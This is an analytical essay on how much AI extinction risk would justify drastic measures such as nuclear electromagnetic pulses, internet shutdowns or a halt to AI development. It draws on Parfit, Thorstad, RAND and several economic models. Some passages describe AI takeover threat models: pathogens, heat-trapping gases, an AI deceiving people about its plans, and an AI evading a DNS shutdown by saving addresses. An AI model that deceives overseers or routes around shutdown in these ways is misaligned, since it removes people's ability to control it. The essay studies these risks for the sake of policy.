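### When the measure could itself cause extinction

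The calculation so far has assumed that the measure would kill a billion people at worst, but some measures might do more harm. Other nuclear powers might respond to a campaign of electromagnetic pulses with their own missiles, and *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) says that the worst outcome of a nuclear war could include human extinction.

Suppose, then, that the measure has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. D and L are now both 8 billion. If the measure would still certainly kill 10 million people and remove a fifth of the AI risk, the formula splits into two parts:

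p* = c / (eL) + s / e

The certain deaths contribute about 0.6 per cent, and the chance of causing extinction contributes 5 per cent, for a total of about 5.6 per cent.

Some people think extinction is much worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent all future generations. On this view, D and L are both far larger, and the 10 million certain deaths are negligible by comparison. But the 5 per cent doesn't change, because the value of avoiding extinction appears in both the harm and the benefit and cancels out. This leaves p* = s / e, where s is the chance that the measure causes extinction.

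Suppose a measure cuts the chance of extinction from AI by a fifth but adds about a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction itself. If the chance from AI is 10 per cent, the measure cuts it to 8 per cent, and the added risk brings the total to about 9 per cent. If the chance from AI is 5 per cent, the total stays at about 5 per cent. If it is 3 per cent, the total rises to about 3.4 per cent, and humanity would be safer without the measure.

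If a drastic measure could itself cause extinction, the break-even probability can't fall below s / e, however much someone values future generations. Here s is the chance that the measure causes extinction, and e is the chance that it prevents extinction when the AI would otherwise have killed everyone. So even though extinction would be extremely bad, a tiny chance of it from AI doesn't necessarily justify the measure. If s is greater than e, no level of AI risk can justify it.

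Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, studied a real choice of this kind. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid headed for Earth, but a programme to prepare them might make nuclear war more likely. The programme would help only if it reduced the risk from asteroids by more than it increased the risk from war. Baum couldn't tell which effect was larger, partly because nuclear weapons might make major wars deadlier or might deter them. In a summary for GCRI, the research institute he directs, he guessed, with little confidence, that the programme would make the world more dangerous overall. Asteroids are perhaps the best-measured risk to civilisation, so a similar study of rogue AI would probably be even less conclusive.

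The dangers of a measure also include any that it leaves in place. In a 2014 paper, Baum imagines an advanced AI with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, in a world where humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else if nobody launches it. If only the chance of extinction matters, people should launch it. Baum made up these numbers, but they show how a permanent halt to AI could do harm if the technology would have prevented other disasters. He also considers a case in which people could stop an AI only by giving up the internet and perhaps other electronics. That might limit civilisation's prospects so severely that people would do better to leave the AI running and hope for the best.

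If the AI threatens only a survivable catastrophe, anyone who thinks extinction outweighs everything else would have to reject a measure with any chance of causing extinction. Baum makes a similar argument about geoengineering. Civilisation might survive ordinary global warming but collapse if a geoengineering programme suddenly stopped and temperatures rose quickly. If so, he thinks it may be best to abstain from geoengineering, no matter how painful the warming or how unlikely the sudden stop.

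This argument gives the extinction-only rule some support, but only for measures that could themselves cause extinction. It would also forbid too much if people applied it strictly. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance was extremely small but wanted more work on the question. Strictly applied, the argument would have forbidden the test however many lives it might have saved. It would also forbid almost any large project that somebody could imagine having a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction.

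### How much depends on effectiveness

Every result depends heavily on e, the number that officials would know least about. Halving it doubles both the break-even probability and the smallest loss that could justify the measure. The table repeats the invented example with different values of e. Its last column covers the case where the measure has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and only extinction matters.

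| Share of the AI risk removed | Smallest loss that could justify the measure | Break-even probability if AI would kill 8 billion | Break-even probability if AI would kill 500 million | Break-even probability if both could cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million deaths | 0.75% | 12% | 1% |
| 50% | 120 million | 1.5% | 24% | 2% |
| 20% | 300 million | 3.75% | 60% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.2 billion | 15% | None is high enough | 20% |
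| 1% | 6 billion | 75% | None is high enough | 100% |

The case for a mild measure is much less sensitive to how much of the risk it removes. If suspending a model removed only 1 per cent of the risk rather than half, the smallest loss that could justify it would rise from 200 deaths to 10,000. Against a disaster that would kill a million people, the break-even probability would still be only 1 per cent.

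Officials who are unsure about e can still use the formula. If they thought a measure was equally likely to remove 40 per cent of the risk or none of it, they should use the average, 20 per cent, which leaves the break-even probability for extinction at 3.75 per cent. But they would need some basis for the average, and a first guess may well be too high, for two reasons.

Officials could use milder measures instead of a drastic one. Stewart and Mueller treated each precaution as one layer among many, because a guard on the plane adds little if a locked door would have stopped the hijackers. Baum similarly thought that only the largest and most imminent asteroids might require nuclear explosives, since other methods could deflect the rest.

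In the invented example, suppose that cutting the power to known data centres would kill 1 million people and remove 15 per cent of the AI risk. The drastic measure would remove 20 per cent, only 5 percentage points more, and would cause 59 million more expected deaths. For a threat to all 8 billion people, the break-even probability for choosing the drastic measure over the power cut is nearly 15 per cent. Even if the catastrophe were certain, it would have to kill about 1.2 billion people to justify that choice.

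The other reason is that a rogue AI might adapt. Some critics think this kind of calculation is badly suited to terrorism because terrorists change their plans in response to precautions. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are neither very intelligent nor very adaptable, citing interviews and court records that describe militants as poor planners and prone to mistakes. This may be a good answer for terrorism, but it offers little reassurance about an AI capable enough that people would consider using nuclear pulses against it.

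An internet shutdown could fail in this way. Vermeer thinks one of the more practical methods would be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate those servers are headquartered in the United States. About a day after the servers were disabled, most attempts to look up a website would fail. But a capable AI could save the numerical addresses and keep communicating. The shutdown would then do enormous harm to people, and e would be close to zero.

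### Objections to expected-value reasoning

Critics object that the formula adds up harms to different people as if one person bore them all, although the people who die in a blackout gain nothing from it.

Defenders answer that officials can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because then other people may die. They can add that almost everyone might agree to the measure in advance. In the invented example, if AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the measure lowers a typical person's chance of dying from 10 per cent to just under 9 per cent. This is a good answer if the harm falls roughly evenly, but a much weaker one for someone on a ventilator or in a country directly under the pulses.

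Officials can also use the formula to give extra weight to the harm they cause. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such a weight for patients who mind harm from a treatment more than harm from the disease. If officials counted each death from the measure as three deaths from AI, the break-even probability for extinction in the example would rise from 3.75 to 11.25 per cent, and the smallest loss that could justify the measure would be 900 million deaths. But no weight would satisfy a critic who thinks people have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others.

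A related objection is that averages don't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. Stewart and Mueller note that governments normally weigh risks by their averages, because governments can absorb losses that would ruin an individual. That reasoning doesn't hold when the loss might include the government itself, or everyone. Officials could give extra weight to the largest disasters, which would lower the break-even probability for preventing extinction. But they would have to give the same weight to any huge disaster that the measure might cause.

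Finally, the inputs are guesses. Defenders reply that officials don't need a precise estimate of the probability of catastrophe, only a judgement about whether it is above or below the break-even figure. Sometimes the two are far enough apart to make that easy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the benefits of science with the danger that it will lead to biological catastrophes. It finds that they would break even if those catastrophes killed an average of 0.16 per cent of humanity a year. That is about 77 times the rate implied by the forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Their forecasts could be 50 times too low and the benefits would still outweigh the danger. The margin is much smaller for experts in the field, whose forecasts imply a rate about a quarter of the break-even figure.

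Jones defends his own estimates in a similar way. He calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which could justify spending 5 per cent of national income a year for two decades to reduce the danger from AI. He told Stanford GSB (2026), the website of Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly how much to spend, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." But he was discussing money, and he acknowledges that even his 5 per cent figure depends on how effective the spending would be.

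Drastic measures leave much less room for error. If two officials agreed on everything in the invented example except e, which one put at 50 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, their break-even probabilities for extinction would be 1.5 and 75 per cent. They would therefore disagree about what to do at almost any level of risk that people seriously discuss. A defender of the method would say that they at least know what they disagree about, whereas officials who relied on instinct would make the same guesses without noticing.

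## Whether extinction differs in kind from a catastrophe that people survive

A break-even calculation that counts only deaths ranks extinction just above a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Some people think this badly understates the loss. One survey respondent, in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, argued that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. If extinction is a different kind of loss, the extinction-only rule has a principled basis. If it is only a slightly larger loss, the rule would let officials act against a disaster that killed everyone but not against one that spared a few thousand people.

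### Parfit's comparison

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population of about 8 billion, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion people, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between that war and extinction. He thought the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction was far bigger, because the last 80 million deaths would also end the human future.

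His argument needs four premises:

1. The survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild.
2. If they did, far more people could live in the future than are alive now. Parfit noted that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old.
3. Most of those people would have good lives.
4. It is a great loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.

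If all four are true, the 99 per cent war delays most of what is valuable about humanity, while extinction destroys it.

Each premise is open to doubt. Someone who thinks the survivors would never recover should regard a war that kills 99 per cent of people as nearly as bad as extinction, and someone who expects the future to be miserable may not regard extinction as a loss. The fourth premise is the most controversial, but Parfit thought that some people could reach his conclusion without it, because they might care less about the number of happy lives than about science, art and moral progress, which may have barely begun.

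The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction could prevent. His conservative figure, cited in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), was at least 10^16 lives of normal length, which assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

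Counting future lives greatly lowers the break-even probability. For the invented measure that causes 60 million expected deaths and removes a fifth of the AI risk, the break-even probability of extinction is 3.75 per cent if only the deaths of people now alive count. If Bostrom's 10^16 lives count as well, it falls to about 3 in 100 million, so almost any suspicion about an AI would justify the measure.

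Some people take this as a sign that the argument is flawed. But even someone who accepts it should require a higher probability before using the measure, because the measure might itself lead to extinction. If the chance of that were only one in 20,000, the break-even probability would be about 0.025 per cent, more than 8,000 times higher.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

Critics of the fourth premise say that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that nobody suffers from never having existed. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. In the version most relevant here, the only people who count are those alive now and those who will be born whatever officials decide.

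On this view, extinction means 8 billion deaths and the 99 per cent war means 7.92 billion, a difference of 1 per cent. The invented measure breaks even at a 3.75 per cent chance of extinction, or at about a 3.79 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people. The extinction-only rule would then be very hard to defend, because it could permit the measure when there was a 4 per cent chance of extinction but would forbid it when 7.92 billion people were certain to die.

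The person-affecting view fits some common moral beliefs. Few people think a couple does wrong by not having a child who would have been happy. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

The view also has consequences that few people accept. If everyone alive became painlessly infertile, only the sadness and hardship of the last generation would matter on this view. Parfit also pointed out that any large policy changes who meets whom, and so which children are born. If officials buried waste that poisoned people two centuries later, most of the victims would owe their existence to that decision, so the view would exclude them because it covers only people who would have existed anyway.

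A compromise is to give possible future people much less weight than people who are alive. If each of Bostrom's 10^16 lives counted for a millionth of a present life, losing them would add the equivalent of 10 billion deaths to the 8 billion, and the break-even probability would be about 1.7 per cent. Extinction would then be more than twice as bad as the 99 per cent war, which is a big difference but hardly one in kind.

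### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, but doubts there will be so many of them. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he points out that surviving one danger is worth less if others will follow.

In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same chance, r, of ending humanity. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, both this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

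v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, this comes to 4v, or four centuries' worth of value. Bostrom's billion years is ten million centuries, but at that risk humanity would have almost no chance of lasting even a hundred centuries.

Suppose a policy removes a share f of this century's risk and doesn't affect later centuries. In this model the gain is f times v, the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect, and the two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of value. People who think extinction is very likely therefore can't assume that preventing it now has astronomical value, unless they expect the danger to pass.

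Many of them believe humanity is in a "time of perils" that will end when people learn to manage dangerous technologies or settle other planets. Thorstad replies that the risk would have to fall soon, to a very low level, and stay there, and he doesn't find the arguments for this convincing. A colony on Mars might survive an asteroid hitting Earth, but it would be less useful against a rogue AI that could reach Mars too.

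A better reply relies on uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk will stay at 20 per cent a century and a 10 per cent chance that it will drop to 0.1 per cent. If it drops, humanity can expect about a thousand more centuries, so the average over both possibilities is about 100 centuries. Even a small chance of safety can therefore make the expected future long. But the decision then depends on a guess about risk in the very distant future, and officials have little evidence for that guess.

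The table shows how much these assumptions matter for the invented measure, if 8 billion people live in each future century.

| What counts as lost | Total lives | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, when 99% of them die | 7.92 billion | 3.79% |
| People alive now, when all of them die | 8 billion | 3.75% |
| Future people too, with a 20% extinction risk every century | 40 billion | 0.75% |
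| Future people too, with a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% | About 840 billion | About 0.04% |
| Future people too, with a 0.1% risk every century | 8,000 billion | About 0.004% |
| Bostrom's 10^16 lives | 10 million billion | 0.000003% |

Thorstad's argument also implies a smaller difference between extinction and a catastrophe that people survive. Suppose a war killed 99 per cent of people and the survivors needed a thousand years to rebuild. If the risk of extinction were 20 per cent a century, they would have only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the war would destroy most of the future that extinction would.

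He therefore gives a good reason to reject the claim that preventing extinction is worth almost any sacrifice. But he doesn't show that extinction is only as bad as the deaths it directly causes. Even if the risk of extinction were 20 per cent a century, it would mean the loss of five times as many lives as it ended directly.

### What people say about extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They replaced his war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99 to 80 per cent, which made recovery more believable. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as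 finding extinction uniquely bad.

Some participants read only the basic question. Others read a version about zebras, a version in which people became sterile instead of dying, or a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. Another group read that, unless humanity went extinct, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | Basic question | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Very good future |
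|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public (1,251 people) | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| US public (855) | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students (196) | 37% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) | 86% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 95% |

Most participants answered as Parfit had expected. The researchers think they focused on the victims and neglected the long term, which would explain why the answers changed when the victims were zebras or when people became sterile and nobody died. The sterility result was not statistically significant in the American sample. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

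This is some, but not very strong, evidence that people would move towards Parfit's view if they thought about it longer. The description of a very good future included two of Parfit's premises, that humanity would recover and that people would be much happier. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been thinking about culture rather than unborn people. After reading the description, 23 per cent of the British participants who answered and 33 per cent of the Americans still didn't find extinction uniquely bad.

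In a follow-up study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely extinction this century would have to be to make preventing it the very highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 per cent among 185 Americans and 40 per cent among 143 Chinese participants. The two groups' median estimates of the actual chance were 5 and 15 per cent respectively.

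These answers don't give a risk threshold for drastic measures, because whether a problem should be the top priority is a separate question from whether it justifies a drastic and possibly harmful response. The answers were also easy to change. In another experiment, the median answer for extinction was 9.5 per cent among participants who first considered a risk to a city of a million people, and 20 per cent among those who didn't. But the first group put no more weight on preventing extinction when they compared it with healthcare or education. Officials who justified a drastic measure by the value of future generations would be relying on a judgement that much of the public doesn't share, at least at first.

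### Hard cases for the extinction-only rule

Neither of the main moral views supports the extinction-only rule. On one view, only people who will exist anyway matter, so extinction is hardly worse than a disaster that kills 99 per cent of them. On the other, extinction is worse because the future is lost, but then other ways of losing that future should matter too.

One is a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Suppose a billion people survive an AI catastrophe but can never again support more than a few scattered farming villages. Parfit's argument applies to this almost as well as to extinction, so anyone who uses it to defend the rule should be willing to extend the rule to such a collapse. But officials would have trouble recognising one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Before the disaster,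 officials would know even less, and they might treat every forecast of a very bad collapse as a forecast of a permanent one.

Permanent subjection to AI is harder to judge because it need not kill anyone. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh considers more than the loss of autonomy. She argues that if AI systems took so many resources that average human wellbeing was very low, this could be on a par with extinction.

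Treating subjection like extinction seems plausible if people are miserable. If they are healthy and comfortable but have no say over their future, opinions will differ much more. Someone who dies in a blackout meant to prevent comfortable subjection loses decades of a fairly good life, which many people would prefer to death. But people who can't remove their rulers have no protection if the rulers later treat them worse. A rule that covered subjection would also be easier to abuse than one that covered only extinction, since politicians often describe their opponents' plans as the end of freedom.

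Subjection could also arrive too gradually for an emergency measure to help. Setting off a nuclear pulse, for example, would not repair institutions that had been weakening for decades. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the researcher Jonathan Welburn described a worst case in which the owners of AI hold all the new wealth and make all the decisions. He thought this could do harm for generations without being permanent. Vredenburgh compares such risks to a financial crisis, in which banks become more fragile for years before a shock brings them down.

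A disaster that people survive but that makes later extinction more likely is the remaining hard case. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* describes Baum's work on a "double catastrophe", in which a second disaster strikes while civilisation is still suffering from the first, and the two together might cause extinction.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 500 million people and leave a 5 per cent chance that the weakened survivors would later die out. Counting that chance raises the expected loss from 500 million to 875 million deaths and lowers the break-even probability for the invented measure from 60 to about 34 per cent. If future people also count, and humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, the break-even probability falls to about 12 per cent.

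A defender of the rule could say that a 5 per cent chance of later extinction is a threat of extinction, so the rule already covers this case. But almost any very large disaster has some chance of eventually leading to extinction, so on that reading the rule would exclude very little.

The rule's other defence, which doesn't depend on future generations, is that patients who die in a blackout would soon have died anyway if the AI was about to kill everyone. But the same is true of 99 in every 100 patients if the AI was going to kill 99 per cent of people. Officials would also rarely be certain of extinction. If they acted on a 10 per cent chance, there was a 90 per cent chance that the AI would not have killed the patients. The strength of this defence therefore depends on each patient's chance of dying anyway, which can be much higher in a nearly certain catastrophe that some people survive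 than in an unlikely extinction.

### RAND's study of extinction

Even if extinction is morally special, a rule based on it is useful only if someone can tell a threat of extinction from a lesser threat. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, is one of the few attempts to work out what killing everyone would require.

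In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer described how the study team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The team then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

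They thought nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not hit everyone, the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs did. Billions might die, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild.

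Disease worried the team more. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough to eventually revive the species. But a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI's main difficulty would be finding the communities that isolated themselves and infecting them or killing them in some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out.

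The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would be enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide alone would not do. The report classed this as a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how much an AI would add to what people could already do.

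The team concluded that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody was trying to cause it. An AI would need to have extinction as its goal and control the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help it or deceive them about its plans, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any of these capabilities would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps by accident.

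The nuclear result is awkward for the extinction-only rule. Suppose officials knew that an AI was about to launch every nuclear weapon in the world. If RAND is right, people would probably survive, so the rule, read literally, would forbid any drastic measure to stop the launch. A defender could reply that the survivors might die out later. The report warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and that an AI might combine methods, such as using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic. But if the rule counts this indirect route to extinction, it would permit drastic measures against almost any very large disaster.

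The strongest criticism of the study is that an AI might not need to kill everyone at once. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) argues that people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at its own pace.

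The Dutch comparison is loose, because the German army had already invaded. But the Observatory is right that taking control could be much easier than killing everyone directly, and an AI in control would face fewer obstacles to killing everyone later. The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This is reasonable, though the Observatory doesn't describe a fourth, and one reader replied that a concrete example would have helped.

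RAND's study is therefore better evidence about the obstacles to extinction than about its probability. Vermeer makes a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), which quotes him as saying that forecasts of AI extinction are "better understood as prophecies" and that all of them involve untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. This is a problem both for anyone who claims that the risk is high and for anyone who claims to know that it is very low. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise found few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat.

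### The probability of extinction given catastrophe

A single estimate of "doom" can cover both extinction and catastrophes that people survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a "catastrophic outcome" alongside other people's estimates of doom, although many catastrophic outcomes would leave most people alive. By contrast, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND assessment prompted by a US law, used separate terms for incidents that set civilisation back worldwide and those that cause extinction.

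*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, makes the separation mathematical. Let p_cat be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Let Q_cat be the probability that, if this happens, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The probability of a catastrophe that ends in one of those outcomes is

p_cat × (1 − Q_cat)

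The paper doesn't estimate either number. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 95 per cent chance of avoiding all three outcomes if it happens. The probability of an existential catastrophe by this route is then 0.5 per cent. If extinction accounts for a fifth of that, its probability is 0.1 per cent. Officials with the same forecast would compare their risk threshold with 10 per cent if it covered any catastrophe of that size, 0.5 per cent if it covered existential catastrophes, and 0.1 per cent if it covered only extinction.

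In practice, the three outcomes can overlap. A permanent collapse, for example, could also leave the survivors under an AI's control. The paper warns that because the outcomes may not be independent, you can't generally multiply the chances of avoiding each one to find the chance of avoiding all three.

Officials would also have much better evidence about p_cat than about Q_cat. They can study attacks by AI systems, test power grids and look at how previous disasters spread. But AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so there is no record of how often people recover from one. Even in an emergency, officials might learn from the logs that an AI had broken into laboratories or power stations, but not whether the last isolated communities would survive. An official who applied the extinction-only rule strictly might therefore never feel sure enough to act, and one who wanted to act could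 assert without evidence that nobody would survive.

Separating the two probabilities also suggests alternatives to drastic measures. In the illustration, there is a 5 per cent chance that a catastrophe would become existential. If food stores, shelters and protected seed banks halved that chance, they would reduce this existential risk as much as a drastic measure that halved the chance of the catastrophe itself. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction should find these preparations attractive because, unlike some drastic measures, stockpiling food doesn't kill anyone. But the preparations would do much less for the millions or billions who would die before the recovery began, and anyone who thinks those deaths matter would still want to prevent the catastrophe. A drastic measure could even make recovery less likely, for example if nuclear pulses destroyed the equipment that survivors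 would need to rebuild.

The formula leaves out existential outcomes that happen without a catastrophe on that scale, and the paper adds them as a separate term. For example, people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take any of them back. No sudden disaster would call for an internet shutdown, and by the time officials agreed that humanity had lost control, they might no longer have the authority to order a shutdown.

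## How much extinction risk would justify halting AI development

The main harm from a preventive halt would be losing the good that AI would otherwise have done, such as raising incomes and curing diseases. A halt need not kill anyone directly, so in the break-even formula these lost benefits replace the people who would die in a blackout. Three economists and a philosopher have tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for the benefits. Their answers range from about 0.001 per cent to 97 per cent, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions about what people value and what AI could deliver.

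### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with the 2 per cent the United States has averaged for 150 years, but that each year of using it would carry a chance of killing everyone. Society can stop using the AI at any time, which ends the danger and the rapid growth but lets people keep the income they have gained.

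He weighs the benefit of one more year of AI against the risk of extinction. American policymakers value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of losing all future years is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption in each of them. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent, so it is worth a 1 per cent risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent and society should never start. The break-even risk at today's incomes is about 1.7 per cent a year.

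How long society should continue developing AI depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and with a curvature of 3, a quarter as much. In both of these cases, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income grows.

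In Jones's model, if AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year, a society with logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1) should use it for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance that everyone would die in that time. With a curvature of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4 per cent risk. With a curvature of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years. Jones describes his yearly risks as "completely made up" and his growth rate as generous, so these results mainly show how much the stopping time depends on the curvature.

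His second model is closer to a decision about a permanent halt. Society either adopts the AI and takes a single, immediate risk of extinction, or gives it up for good and keeps growing at 2 per cent. The break-even risk of extinction is 35 per cent with nearly logarithmic utility, 4.9 per cent with a curvature of 2, and 1.9 per cent with a curvature of 3.

If the AI instead made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the last two figures would rise only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent. With a curvature of 2, Jones's numbers imply that Americans already have six-sevenths of the maximum wellbeing that income could give them, and ordinary growth would bring them closer to that maximum anyway.

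### A much lower threshold

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far lower figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where p(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity whether to build an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without the AI, the economy grows at 1.75 per cent a year. If it is built, it takes over the main decisions and growth may reach 30 per cent, but everyone dies at once if its goals turn out to be wrong.

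In the paper's main example, with a curvature of 1.5 and future wellbeing discounted by 3 per cent a year, the planner would accept a risk of at most about 0.28 per cent. The paper's text prints this as 0.0028 per cent, but its table gives 0.0028 as a proportion. The limit falls to about 0.001 per cent with a curvature of 2 and rises to 45 per cent with logarithmic utility.

The lowest figures depend on an odd assumption about how well off people already are. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive. That can't be right, and the model appears to measure consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. People in the main example are therefore so close to maximum wellbeing that no amount of growth could raise their wellbeing by even half a per cent. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared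 with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's value would raise the break-even probability in the main example from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner also find that the planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, even when that risk is small and even with logarithmic utility. If no amount of spending could remove the risk entirely, the planner might prefer not to build the AI. The same very high value of life probably inflates this result too, but Jones reached a similar conclusion about spending with a more ordinary value of life.

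### Spending to reduce the risk

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. The answer depends on the size of the risk, how much the spending would reduce it, and the value of the lives at stake. In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it.

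The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only the lives of people now alive. If people today also cared about one future generation as large as their own, the best policy would be to spend 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an extinction risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations but zero in 33 per cent, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

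For comparison, he points out that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the chance of dying was about 0.3 per cent. This helps show that such sums are possible, though he doesn't claim the pandemic response was the right size.

The weak point is how effective the spending would be. Eight per cent of American GDP is more than $2 trillion a year, and there is little evidence about what safety researchers could do with that much money. The case for a halt would be weaker if they could reduce the risk a lot, because a halt would have less risk left to remove. If they could do almost nothing, the optimal spending in Jones's model would be zero, and a halt might be the only way to reduce the risk.

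### Longer lives

Jones's low break-even probabilities rise sharply if AI also helps people live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, 1 per cent of people die each year without advanced AI, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If AI halved that rate, life expectancy would double to 200 years. The break-even probability would rise from 35 to 57 per cent with nearly logarithmic utility, from 4.9 to 29 per cent with a curvature of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent with a curvature of 3.

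Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. To somebody who cares only about staying alive, reducing the risk of dying from disease is as good as reducing the risk of extinction by the same amount. For anyone to whom extra income quickly loses value as they get richer, the case against halting AI development therefore depends much more on medical progress than on economic growth.

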